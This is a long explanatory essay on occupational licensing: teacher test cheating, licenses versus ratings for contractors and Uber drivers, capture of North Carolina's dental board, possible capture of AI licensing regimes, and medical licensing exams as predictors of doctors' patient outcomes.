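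Altering answer sheets tends to leave two signs. Many pupils in the class give the same run of answers, sometimes getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The class's scores also jump that year and fall back the next, because the pupils never learned the material. In honest classrooms the two signs are only weakly related, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms would show both by chance and counted how many more did. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method detected only 4% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

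Cheating by teachers rose after 1996 only in classrooms with low-achieving pupils, where the new rules mattered most. It was about 50% more likely when teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Cheating also distorts the value-added scores of two teachers, because the teacher who cheats gets credit for a false gain and the next year's teacher starts from an inflated baseline.

The city then let Jacob and Levitt check their method, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). A few weeks after the official test in 2002, it retested over 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. In the classrooms they most suspected, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points over the year on the official test, twice the city average, but by only 12.6 points on the retest. Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1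 on the retest.

The second group is good evidence for the defenders of value-added, because it shows that large gains can be real and that an auditor can tell them from false ones. According to The Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the research estimated that cheating occurred in about 2% of classrooms and accounted for no more than 10% of the city's score gains. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary safeguards, like those for college admission tests, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at low cost. The obvious safeguard is to keep teachers away from their own pupils' answer sheets. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an AI system should not be the only one grading its outputs.

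Retesting does not catch every way of gaming a score. Schools can drop subjects that are not on the test or move weak pupils into special education, where their scores may not count. A pupil drilled on the tested material will also pass a retest without cheating. Kane and colleagues favored judging teachers by their results, which they considered objective and cheap to measure, but they warned that higher stakes could encourage cheating and narrower teaching. When they wrote, no state or district had found a system that balanced those risks against the risk of keeping bad teachers and losing good ones.

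## Home contractors and Uber drivers: licenses compared with ratings and sensor data

An online platform can collect a rating after every job, while a school system gets one set of test results a year for each teacher. Uber also uses the sensors in its drivers' phones to record how they brake and accelerate. Two studies of such records found that licenses made little difference to anything the platforms measured. Whether ratings could replace licenses depends on what the platforms don't measure.

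### What a license badge is worth to customers

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home contractors. A customer describes a job and contractors send bids. Each bid shows the contractor's price, average rating out of five stars, number of reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming that the contractor holds a license.

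Farronato and colleagues used a delay in license verification to separate the badge's effect from other differences between contractors. The platform takes a median of six days to verify an uploaded license, and displays the badge only after that. The same contractor therefore bids for a few days with a license but no badge, and then with both. The platform's employees said that the length of the delay did not depend on the contractor.

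The 2020 working paper by Farronato and colleagues, which gives the full method, covers 1.87 million bids from eight months of 2015. Contractors with a badge made 12% of the bids, and 7% of all bids led to a recorded hire. A contractor's chance of winning a job did not change noticeably when the badge appeared, but it rose by 2.8 percentage points around the time of the contractor's first review, which usually gave five stars.

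They also estimated the effects of the badge, price and reviews together. Leaving out minor terms, the equation is:

hired = β1·submitted + β2·verified + β3·ln(price + 1) + β4·ln(reviews + 1) + β5·rating + ε

Here *hired* is 1 if the bid won and 0 if it lost, *submitted* is 1 once the contractor has uploaded a license, and *verified* is 1 once customers can see the badge. Because the equation controls for the upload, β2 measures how much the visible badge changes the chance of being hired. In the simplest version of the equation, β2 is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.004.

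The effect of price is harder to estimate because better contractors may charge more. Farronato and colleagues corrected for this using the distance between contractor and customer. A contractor who drives farther will charge more without doing better work, so price differences due to distance show how customers respond to price alone. The researchers made a similar correction for reviews. In the version with the most adjustments, β2 rises to 0.015, which is borderline significant. Even then, a badge is worth only about as much as a few dollars off a $200 bid, or a rating 0.06 stars higher.

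These estimates are less precise than they look. An increase of 0.9 percentage points is within the simplest estimate's margin of error, and it would mean about one eighth more work for a contractor who wins 7% of bids. There is also weak evidence that the badge helps contractors with no previous hires through the site. The 2024 version reports some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes, which would fit with this, since newcomers have no reviews.

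Farronato and colleagues also surveyed 5,219 people who had hired a home contractor in the past year. Fewer than 40 of them mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing the contractor. Sixty-one percent knew that their contractor had a license, but about half of these had found out only when they signed the contract.

Licensing may still be useful to customers even if they don't check for it. Few airline passengers ask to see the pilot's license, because they assume the law keeps unqualified pilots out of the cockpit. People hiring an electrician may think the same way. In the survey, 53% of respondents supported licensing laws and 16% opposed them.

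### Prices and satisfaction in stricter states

Farronato and colleagues compared states to find out whether stricter licensing rules lead to better work. They scored how strict the rules were for each occupation in each state. Massachusetts's rules for painters, which only require them to pay $250, score about one standard deviation below the average. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers score about one standard deviation above it. They require plumbers to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience.

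Across about 924,000 requests, licensing rules that were one standard deviation stricter were associated with 2.2% fewer bids and 3.2% higher prices paid. Customers were not measurably more likely to give five stars or to use the site again. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the margin of error on the change in this share runs from a fall of about 0.5 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, so any gain in customer satisfaction was probably small.

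The price effect was much larger for expensive jobs. When a job was likely to cost more than $1,000, the same increase in stringency raised the price by over 20%. The share of five-star reviews also rose by about 1.4 percentage points more than it did for cheaper jobs. Customers may therefore get some benefit from the higher price on large projects, but the result for reviews is only borderline significant and is one of many such comparisons.

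Two features of the comparison make it more likely to find no effect. For each occupation, Farronato and colleagues excluded states that did not regulate it, so they compared strict licenses with lax ones, and their results don't show what would happen without a license. Customers who pay more may also expect more, so if a stricter rule raised both the price and the standard of work, ratings could stay the same.

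### Licensed and unlicensed Uber drivers

Sensor data don't depend on customers' expectations, because a phone registers a hard stop the same way whatever the passenger paid. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) used both ratings and sensor data to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers in two places.

New York City requires Uber drivers to take a defensive driving course, a 24-hour course on the for-hire trade and a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and to pass a fingerprint check. This costs at least $2,000 up front, according to CLEAR, a Department of Labor clearinghouse that grades employment research. New Jersey requires no occupational license but lets drivers licensed in New York City pick up passengers in the state, so licensed and unlicensed drivers both work there.

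Such a comparison would normally be unfair, because the two groups could choose different work. Licensed drivers might prefer business travelers and leave late-night trips from bars to others. Uber's dispatch system largely prevents this by offering each trip to the nearest driver. If a licensed driver is three minutes from a passenger in Hoboken and an unlicensed driver is four minutes away, the licensed driver gets the trip. Ten minutes later, the unlicensed driver may be closer. Which driver is closer is mostly luck, so over many trips both groups should carry similar passengers on similar routes.

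Hicks's 2022 dissertation, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, used an earlier version of this design and compared only trips on which one of the two closest drivers was licensed and the other was not. An undated early draft by Hall, Hicks and colleagues also covered Newark airport, where Uber puts drivers in a queue. Drivers don't know their place in the queue or which trip they will get, which makes it even harder for them to choose trips.

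The New Jersey data cover a year from July 2016, with about 481,000 trips by licensed drivers and 983,000 by unlicensed ones. In the early draft's tables, passengers rated licensed drivers about 0.05 stars lower than unlicensed drivers, who averaged 4.77. That difference is equivalent to one passenger in twenty giving four stars instead of five. But licensed drivers drove slightly more smoothly. More than a fifth of the braking was hard on 13.9% of unlicensed drivers' trips, and this share was about 0.7 percentage points lower for licensed drivers.

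Houston required Uber drivers to have a license and pass a fingerprint check until May 2017, when a Texas law overrode the city's rules. Drivers who had never held the license could then pick up passengers there too. The dissertation compared about 83,000 trips by previously licensed drivers with 81,000 by the others. According to the Department of Labor's CLEAR, it found that the previously licensed drivers had higher ratings but braked hard more often, the reverse of the New Jersey pattern.

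If licensing made people drive better, the sensor data should show that effect in both places. Hall and colleagues (2026) found no consistent evidence that licensing improves results for passengers. In Houston, they could not distinguish the new entrants from the previously licensed drivers by ratings or driving, even though the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

The dispatch system makes the trips comparable, but not the drivers. For example, New York drivers in New Jersey are away from their usual streets, which may lower their ratings. CLEAR rated the dissertation's causal evidence as low in both places because differences between the drivers other than the license could explain the results. This is a serious objection to conclusions about what the training achieves. It matters less to a passenger, who only wants to know whether a licensed driver will provide a better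 ride.

Houston's fingerprint check was also meant to exclude people with criminal records. Its benefit, if any, would be fewer assaults, and neither average ratings nor sensor data on things like hard braking would reveal much about those. Uber also has an interest in the result, because it can recruit drivers more easily where no license is required. It supplied the data and employed Hall at the time of the early draft. Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company.

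### The wider evidence on licensing and quality

Most research on other occupations also finds little benefit. The table of 29 earlier studies by the Institute for Justice breaks down as follows.

| Occupation | Positive | No effect | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Health care | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Real estate agents | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountants | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
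| Others | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The table has more positive results than negative ones, so it gives little support to the claim that licensing makes work worse. But three of the five positive results concern real estate agents and rely on complaints or disciplinary actions, which are poor measures of quality. The other two come from the study of early midwives, whose licensing reduced mothers' deaths, and a study of teachers in New York City. None of the three studies that used customers' ratings or satisfaction found a positive result.

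A tally like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and "no effect" can mean that a study had too little data to find one. Two of the studies, on florists and tour guides, were also produced by the Institute for Justice, a campaigning group. In *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many*, the institute concedes that research on quality and safety is "comparatively sparse". Still, Farronato and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature and also concluded that studies rarely find better quality under stricter rules.

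Newer studies with more data have reached similar results. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) covers 38 occupations and 15 million American establishments. Licensing requirements were generally not associated with higher customer ratings, and were sometimes associated with lower ones. Counties with licensing also had fewer establishments per person. The Institute for Justice compared Yelp ratings on either side of state borders in nine cases (*Executive Summary*). Seven showed no significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists in New York had better ratings than those in neighboring states with heavier requirements.

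Opponents and defenders of licensing can both cite Janna Johnson's 2026 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, cites it as evidence against the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. Cramer (2026), in *The trade-offs of changing occupational licensing requirements*, cites it for the point that licensing is most useful when customers have trouble judging quality in advance and bad work could endanger health or safety.

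The two readings are compatible, because much of the research covers occupations, such as cosmetology, that don't meet both conditions. After Wisconsin cut the training it requires of cosmetologists by 250 hours, Cramer found no apparent change in the number of disciplinary actions over safety. Disciplinary records could miss some harm, but a bad haircut is seldom dangerous and the customer can see it.

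### Whether ratings can replace licenses

Farronato and colleagues suggest that online reviews have probably reduced the need for regulators to scrutinize contractors. Reviews describe recent work and keep accumulating, while a license may reflect an exam the contractor passed twenty years ago. The case for relying on reviews seems strong for painters, whose customers can judge the work by looking at the walls.

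Ratings are a much weaker check on electricians than on Uber drivers. The customer can see whether the electrician arrived on time and whether the lights come on, but not whether a loose connection behind the wall will overheat in five years. Farronato and colleagues describe a similar case, a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may discover only when it is too late to leave a review. A company that asks an AI model to write software has the same problem if the program runs well on the first day but contains a security flaw that users cannot see, because even thousands of ratings would not reveal it.

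Most contractors also have few reviews. The median bid on the home-services site came from someone with four reviews and an average of 4.9 stars. Even if customers noticed every fault, four satisfied customers in a row would not rule out, at 95% confidence, that a contractor does bad work about half the time.

Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. Nearly 86% of rated Uber trips in the United States between 2012 and early 2017 received five stars, and fewer than 2% received one. If one driver gets five stars on 86% of trips and another on 80%, each would need about 600 rated trips for Uber to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. A full-time driver can collect that many ratings in a few months, but a roofer might not in a whole career.

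Even Uber's records are too small to show whether licensing reduces the worst outcomes. If unlicensed drivers had one serious crash per 100,000 trips, the New Jersey data would contain about ten such crashes among them. Licensed drivers would have about five at the same rate, or two or three if licensing halved the risk. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Evidence from Washington State suggests that hard braking may not be a reliable proxy for crashes, though it is used as one because it is common enough to measure. Seattle and Tacoma required new Uber drivers to take a four-hour online course in defensive driving within sixty days of starting, so many drove both before and after taking it. In their early draft, Hall and colleagues compared the change in their driving with that of drivers in Portland, Oregon, which had no such rule. Safety incidents, which they identified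 from insurance data and Uber's contacts with riders and drivers, became less likely after the course. Hard braking and acceleration showed no clear change. If this preliminary result is right, researchers who relied on sensor data alone would have concluded that the course was useless.

Finally, neither study compared licensing with a market with no checks on who could work. Uber ran its own background check on drivers before they could start, whether or not the city required a license, so deregulation in Houston removed only one of two checks. Uber also supervises drivers much more closely than a licensing board could. *Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) examines its use of ratings, incentives and warnings. Drivers who learned that their ratings put them at risk of removal used their phones less, kept a steadier speed and took more efficient routes,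 according to Stanford GSB's *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*. They continued to drive better even after Uber told them they were no longer at risk.

The studies therefore suggest that a license adds little when a company already screens its workers, records every job and can remove those who perform badly. A city that abolished its license would rely on Uber to maintain those checks. Uber takes a percentage of each fare, so it has a commercial reason to keep passengers safe, but also loses money whenever it removes a busy driver.

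## North Carolina's dental board: how licensing is captured

Most American licensing boards consist largely of people who practice the occupation, so board members' incomes depend partly on how many competitors they let in. This gives them a conflict of interest, even though their boards, unlike Uber, take no share of fares. Capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated group, or another interested party, instead of the public. One well-documented case began with dentists and shopping-mall kiosks in North Carolina.

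### The teeth-whitening letters

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth with peroxide in the early 1990s. In about 2003, kiosks, spas and salons started offering a similar treatment at much lower prices, and the State Board of Dental Examiners received complaints about them. Commissioner Rosch described these complaints in *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, a 2011 decision for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. Almost all of them came from dentists, many of whom earned money from whitening. The dentists often mentioned the newcomers' low prices and rarely mentioned harm to customers.

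The board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six practicing dentists, hygienists elected one hygienist, and the governor appointed one consumer. Candidates could campaign on issues that the board would decide, and no public official could remove an elected member. Fees from dentists and hygienists paid for the board's work. According to the Supreme Court's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015), eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

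A dentist on the board ran the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters to 29 whitening businesses and manufacturers, ordering them to stop practicing dentistry. Some warned that selling whitening services was a crime. In 2007 the board began sending letters in response to complaints without investigating them first. It also asked eleven mall operators not to rent space to whiteners, and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to post a warning to salons. Many of the businesses closed or stopped whitening teeth. One manufacturer lost all its sales in the state, though it later returned.

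The board had no legal power to issue such orders. It could have sued or referred a case to a prosecutor, and a court would then have decided whether whitening was dentistry. The board's case was arguable, because state law defined dentistry to include removing stains from teeth but did not mention whitening. A formal rule on whitening would have gone to an independent state commission for review. By sending letters instead, the board avoided both the courts and the commission.

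The board argued that it was protecting public health. The FTC replied that competitors may not use safety to justify an agreement to shut out their rivals. It also pointed to considerable evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board's own economist agreed that excluding non-dentists would tend to raise prices.

### What the Supreme Court required

The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board was immune from federal antitrust law. Since 1943 the Court has exempted states' own policies from that law, because states often restrict competition for public purposes. The board argued that the exemption covered it because it was a state agency. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, ruling that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it.

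The Supreme Court set a few minimum conditions for supervision. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision as well as the procedure behind it, and must have the power to veto or change it. Having that power is not enough; the supervisor must actually reach a decision. The supervisor also must not work in the market concerned. Nobody in North Carolina's government had reviewed the letters in this way, and officials may not have known about them.

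The majority reasoned that professional standards and private interests can blend in ways that even practitioners find hard to notice, so a board's structure matters more than its members' intentions. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. The Court did not forbid practitioners to run boards, and it left open whether board members could owe damages.

Private antitrust suits against boards followed, but the boards changed little. Ten years later, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compared current state laws with those from before the ruling and found that no state had reduced license holders' share of the seats on its dental board. License holders fill an average of 85% of the seats, and in North Carolina they still have seven of the eight. Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota gave them more seats, and Texas cut its public members from five to two. The foundation,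 which sues licensing boards, concludes that almost every dental board violates the Court's standards. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers only the seats, and the Court allowed practitioners to control a board if the state supervises it.

### How common practitioner control is

*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examined the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. The law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of active license holders, and 78% have explicit authority to make rules. Practitioners have more control in practice than these laws require, because public seats often stay empty and some public members are not allowed to vote. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022) found that governors in dozens of states must choose some board members from lists drawn up by the profession's association. Some boards, especially in cosmetology,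 reserve seats for owners of the schools that sell the required training, according to the Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*.

A board with a practitioner majority can favor its own occupation, but the majority alone doesn't prove that it does. Carollo and colleagues, whose data cover more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, found that states licensed riskier and more complex work earlier and more often, which suggests that licensing laws are not simply a product of lobbying. Over time, however, licensing spread to work where customers needed less protection.

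Practitioners' influence is visible in the same data. The rise in regulation after a state professional association forms, mentioned earlier, was found in nine large occupations that employ about a fifth of licensed workers. Founding a national association had no such effect, which suggests that organized pressure on state legislators matters most. Immigration increased competition in many occupations before states regulated them, and did so less afterward. Public protection and private advantage therefore both seem to have contributed to licensing laws, often for the same occupation.

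Kleiner and Soltas's estimates help explain why practitioners want licensing even when it leaves their occupation worse off overall. They estimate that workers bear about 70% of the welfare loss and customers 30%. Higher wages cover only about 60% of workers' cost for the required training, but grandfathered practitioners get the higher wages without paying for the training. If a license raises pay in a $50,000 job by 15%, each of them gains $7,500 a year. These estimates don't cover dentists, whom every state licenses.

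### Strictness toward newcomers

Allensworth later spent four years attending board meetings in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people from 28 professions. The resulting book, *The Licensing Racket* (2025), describes two failures that seem to contradict each other. Boards make it too hard to enter an occupation and too easy to stay in it after doing serious harm.

Entry requirements tend to grow. Allensworth told the Hoover Institution (2026) that Tennessee's drug and alcohol counselors needed about 1,500 hours of supervised practice in the 1990s, then 3,000 and later 6,000. Their license was at first fairly easy to get and was meant to relieve a shortage of therapists. Barbers and cosmetologists need about 1,500 classroom hours, compared with 1,200 for her law students. Longer training could be worthwhile if it improved the service, but the studies described in earlier sections give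 little reason to expect that in low-risk occupations.

Boards also restrict what people may do once they are working. Some veterinary technicians in Tennessee wanted to start a business giving sick pets medicine at home while the owners were away. The owners could legally give the same treatment themselves, but the veterinarians on the board stopped the business because no veterinarian would be present.

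The clearest evidence of capture comes from which complaints boards pursue. Tennessee's board for alarm-system installers was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety, according to Freakonomics Radio. Most complaints about unlicensed work came from other license holders. Part of the gap may be because it is easier to prove that someone lacks a license than that they did a bad job. But the stated reason for licensing installers was to protect customers from fraud and bad work, and a board that rarely acts on those complaints provides little of that protection.

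### Leniency toward members

At the first meeting Allensworth attended, Tennessee's medical board gave a license back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with eleven patients. It also discussed how to require a chaperone without letting his patients know why. Another doctor broke the terms of his probation by trading in a restricted drug, and the board let him continue under much the same terms. It revoked his license only after a federal court had sentenced him to 18 months in prison and his case had drawn national publicity, and its order still left him a way to return.

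A simple cartel would have reason to expel such people, since each expulsion removes a competitor and protects the profession's reputation. Allensworth argues that doctors on the board can imagine making a mistake themselves and think a colleague deserves another chance. They also hesitate to waste a doctor's expensive training or leave patients without care. Yet the same boards give little weight to shortages when nurse practitioners ask to do more without a doctor's supervision.

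Funding makes the problem worse, because boards usually pay their investigators from license fees, which the members want to keep low for their colleagues. Lenient boards also weaken license holders' fear of losing the license, which is one of the main reasons to trust them. If a board revoked the license in only a quarter of the cases that called for it, the expected penalty for a careless job in the earlier example would fall from $800 to $200.

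In Louisiana, 80% of the doctors who work in prisons have a history of major discipline, Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio. This shows where disciplined doctors end up, and that patients who cannot choose their doctor bear much of the risk. Measuring how often boards are too lenient would require knowing how many doctors did serious harm and what happened to all of them, and most of her evidence on discipline comes from one state. The individual cases are serious and show that a valid license can conceal a known danger, but they aren't enough to estimate how common this is.

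### The defense of practitioners, and possible remedies

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in the dental case, argued that states reasonably want experts to regulate technical work. A dental board of accountants would have less reason to protect dentists' incomes, but it would also know little about dentistry. He added that regulators can be captured in many ways, so counting the practitioners on a board is a crude test of capture. Critics have accused even the FTC of serving the industries it oversees. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* reports that defenders of self-regulation also describe it as a "grand bargain" in which professions receive trust and freedom from interference in return for policing themselves.

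The argument from expertise is strong when a panel must decide whether a surgeon operated badly, but much weaker when dentists decide whether kiosks may undercut them. Allensworth also distinguishes knowing a profession from knowing how to regulate it, which includes skills such as weighing evidence and judging whether a witness is lying. She found medical boards poor at these regulatory skills. A board could take advice from practitioners on technical questions without giving them most of the votes.

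Adding public members may achieve little by itself, because those on American boards often have no relevant training and know neither the profession nor its rules. In the United Kingdom, at least half of the people who regulate doctors are not doctors themselves, and these members are paid and trained. A disciplinary panel typically has three members, usually including a doctor and a lawyer. Allensworth and a colleague compared about five years of cases involving sex with patients or overprescribing, and found that British panels removed many more doctors from practice than Tennessee's board did. The panels' independence may explain the difference, but Britain's public health system differs in so many other ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of independence.

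A comparison within Tennessee avoids some of those differences. A state official regulates cemeteries, while a board dominated by funeral directors regulates funeral homes. Both businesses handle bodies and take payment years in advance, yet Allensworth told the Hoover Institution that the rules for cemeteries are simpler and more reasonable. This is one expert's judgment of two occupations, and it doesn't include a measure of how customers fared.

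The evidence for active state supervision comes mostly from cases where it was missing. North Carolina had a commission to review formal rules, but the dental board never sent it the letters. Supervision therefore has to cover warnings, informal guidance and decisions not to act, as well as published rules. The Texas dental board declared in guidance issued during the pandemic that dentists could not treat patients remotely. The legislature later stopped the board from banning remote dentistry, but only after the Pacific Legal Foundation had sued. Elected officials can therefore correct a board, but someone first has to notice the problem and have the means to challenge it.

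### How AI approval could be captured

An AI license could fail in the same two ways. It could shut out new developers, and it could let established developers keep dangerous systems in use. Human professions could also use their own licenses to keep out AI systems that work well.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. The proposal could protect the public from dangerous models, but it could also protect OpenAI from competition, since a company that already has lawyers, testers and government contacts can bear the cost of approval more easily than a new rival. If approval cost $10 million,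 that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and half for one with $20 million.

Exempting small developers only partly solves this problem, because a growing company would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor. But a rule that benefits incumbents can still be good. Laws against untrained people performing root canals benefit both dentists and patients. Each requirement needs to reduce a specific danger by enough to justify keeping some developers out.

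Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubted that regulators could answer that question yet. They assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found no technical consensus on how to turn aims such as safety and trustworthiness into standards an agency could apply. They also warned that licensing could reduce competition. They were mostly academic researchers and had less to gain from the outcome than OpenAI did, but their caution would suit small developers, and large ones that would prefer no license.

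When nobody agrees on the right test, whoever designs it has considerable power. Rosch cites a case in which the dominant maker of a boiler safety device used its influence in an engineering standards body to block a rival's design. The body was private, but its standards were so influential that the Supreme Court compared it to a government agency. A leading AI developer could gain a similar advantage if the official test measured what its own models did best.

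Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, as dentists do about dentistry, but they can explain how a system works without also choosing or grading the test. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook a bad result, much as a medical board that depends on doctors' fees has a reason to investigate cheaply. A regulator could collect fees from all developers and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company could reward a lenient one.

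Withdrawing approval from a widely used AI model may be even harder than revoking a doctor's license. Medical boards hesitate to waste one person's training, and a model may have cost far more to develop and have thousands of businesses depending on it. If regulators wrote rules before release on which failures would lead to suspension, they would find it harder to excuse each failure as it occurred.

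Professions may also try to keep AI out, as the dentists did with the kiosks. Utah's medical board has objected to a program in which AI renews prescriptions. Such an objection can reflect a real danger to patients, a wish to protect doctors' work, or both. *The AI Medical Services Act*, a 2026 model bill from the Cicero Institute, is meant to prevent this kind of protectionism. The institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies whose AI systems diagnose and treat patients. The bill is meant to help patients who cannot find a doctor, but it also offers investors certainty about liability and insurance payments.

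A new board of eleven members, all chosen by the governor, would issue the licenses. The board would need a two-thirds vote and written findings to restrict what licensed AI may do or to add a major barrier to entry. The findings would have to provide substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that the measure was the least restrictive way to address it. North Carolina's dentists would have struggled to meet that standard, since so few of their complaints mentioned harm.

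The voting rule guards against doctors, but it could also let the AI industry block restrictions. A restriction needs two thirds of the eleven members, or eight votes, so any four members can block it. The bill reserves four seats for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. If a governor filled those seats with allies of the AI industry, the other seven members, including the physician, the nurse, the ethicist and the public representative, could not pass a restriction even if they all agreed. Granting a license would take only a majority of those present, which could be as few as four votes. The governor could also remove any member without giving a reason. That would make it harder for a profession to control the board but easier for politicians to do so. The risk of political control also arises when officials have wide discretion over the release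 of general-purpose models.

The bill does provide for continuing checks. Companies would have to keep a record of each version of their system for two years so that auditors could replay its decisions, and new licensees would begin with a provisional period of up to two years under state supervision. But if the board did not decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 for one that needed a full ethics review, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional license for up to 90 days. Allensworth found that during the pandemic, licensing boards were too small and underfunded to process the medical workers who volunteered to help in other states. If the new board were equally short of staff, some AI systems could start treating patients before anyone outside the company had finished checking them.

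## Medical examinations as an entry test for doctors and for AI

Two groups of health researchers have proposed that AI systems earn a medical license much as doctors do, starting with an examination. Today's models would have little trouble passing it. It is harder to establish whether the score predicts how well a doctor or AI system will treat patients. For doctors, there is decent evidence that it does, though the effect is small.

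### What scores predict for doctors

American doctors must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked doctors' scores to deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019. They studied 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors. They adjusted for the patients' age and other illnesses, and characteristics of the doctors and hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

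About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference amounts to 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The average doctor had 87 patients in the data over three years. At that rate, a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher would have one fewer death among these patients about every 22 years. As with the Southern midwives, nobody could detect such a difference from one practitioner's record, so the examination provides information that would otherwise be very hard to get.

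Other studies had similar results. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. It compared doctors within the same hospital by their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification examination, which is separate from the license. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Within thirty days the difference was 3.5%, but more patients had died by then, so both figures mean about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays.

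The British study *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked weak results in postgraduate examinations to later disciplinary action. It also reports that in an earlier study, by Norcini and colleagues in 2014, foreign-trained doctors with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients a decade later.

Organizations with a stake in the examinations produced much of this evidence. Abulela and colleagues worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE, and Gray works for the board whose certificate he studied. A coauthor said in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that the examinations measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". The study can't establish that, because doctors who score well may also be more careful or work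 harder.

These studies also compare licensed doctors only with one another. People who failed never treated patients on their own, so researchers cannot observe how their patients would have fared. Abulela and colleagues reasonably argue that the true relationship is therefore stronger than the one they measured. But they did not test any particular pass mark, and a license does not show whether a doctor barely passed or excelled.

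Examination scores also leave much of the variation in patients' outcomes unexplained. In the Pennsylvania data, differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. Patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American-trained doctors with similar scores. That gap was larger than the one associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in examination scores.

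### Later careers and recertification

Most doctors take these examinations early and then practice for decades. *Systematic review* (Choudhry et al., 2005) collected 62 comparisons of doctors with different amounts of experience. The more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome in 32 comparisons, worse on some outcomes in another 13, and better on every outcome in only one.

Later research is more favorable to experienced doctors. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered studies published after that review. Of 63 comparisons, 27 at least partly favored experienced doctors, 14 at least partly favored inexperienced ones and 22 showed no relationship. The advantage of experience was clearest for safety, especially in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found that older surgeons' patients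 generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of nonsurgical care favored younger doctors.

One explanation is that surgeons' manual skills improve with practice while other doctors' knowledge goes out of date. However, every study that Heybati and colleagues reviewed had at least a moderate risk of bias, and comparing doctors of different ages cannot easily separate the effect of aging from the effect of training in a different era.

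Recertification should help if doctors' knowledge goes out of date. The American Board of Internal Medicine issued lifetime certificates until 1990, when it began requiring new holders, but not existing ones, to recertify every ten years. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Bradley Gray and colleagues, 2014) used this change to compare 956 internists certified in 1991 with 974 certified in 1989. The groups should have been similar apart from the new rule. The study looked at hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. The medical news site MDedge reported that it found no difference in quality between the groups and slightly lower costs among doctors who had to recertify.

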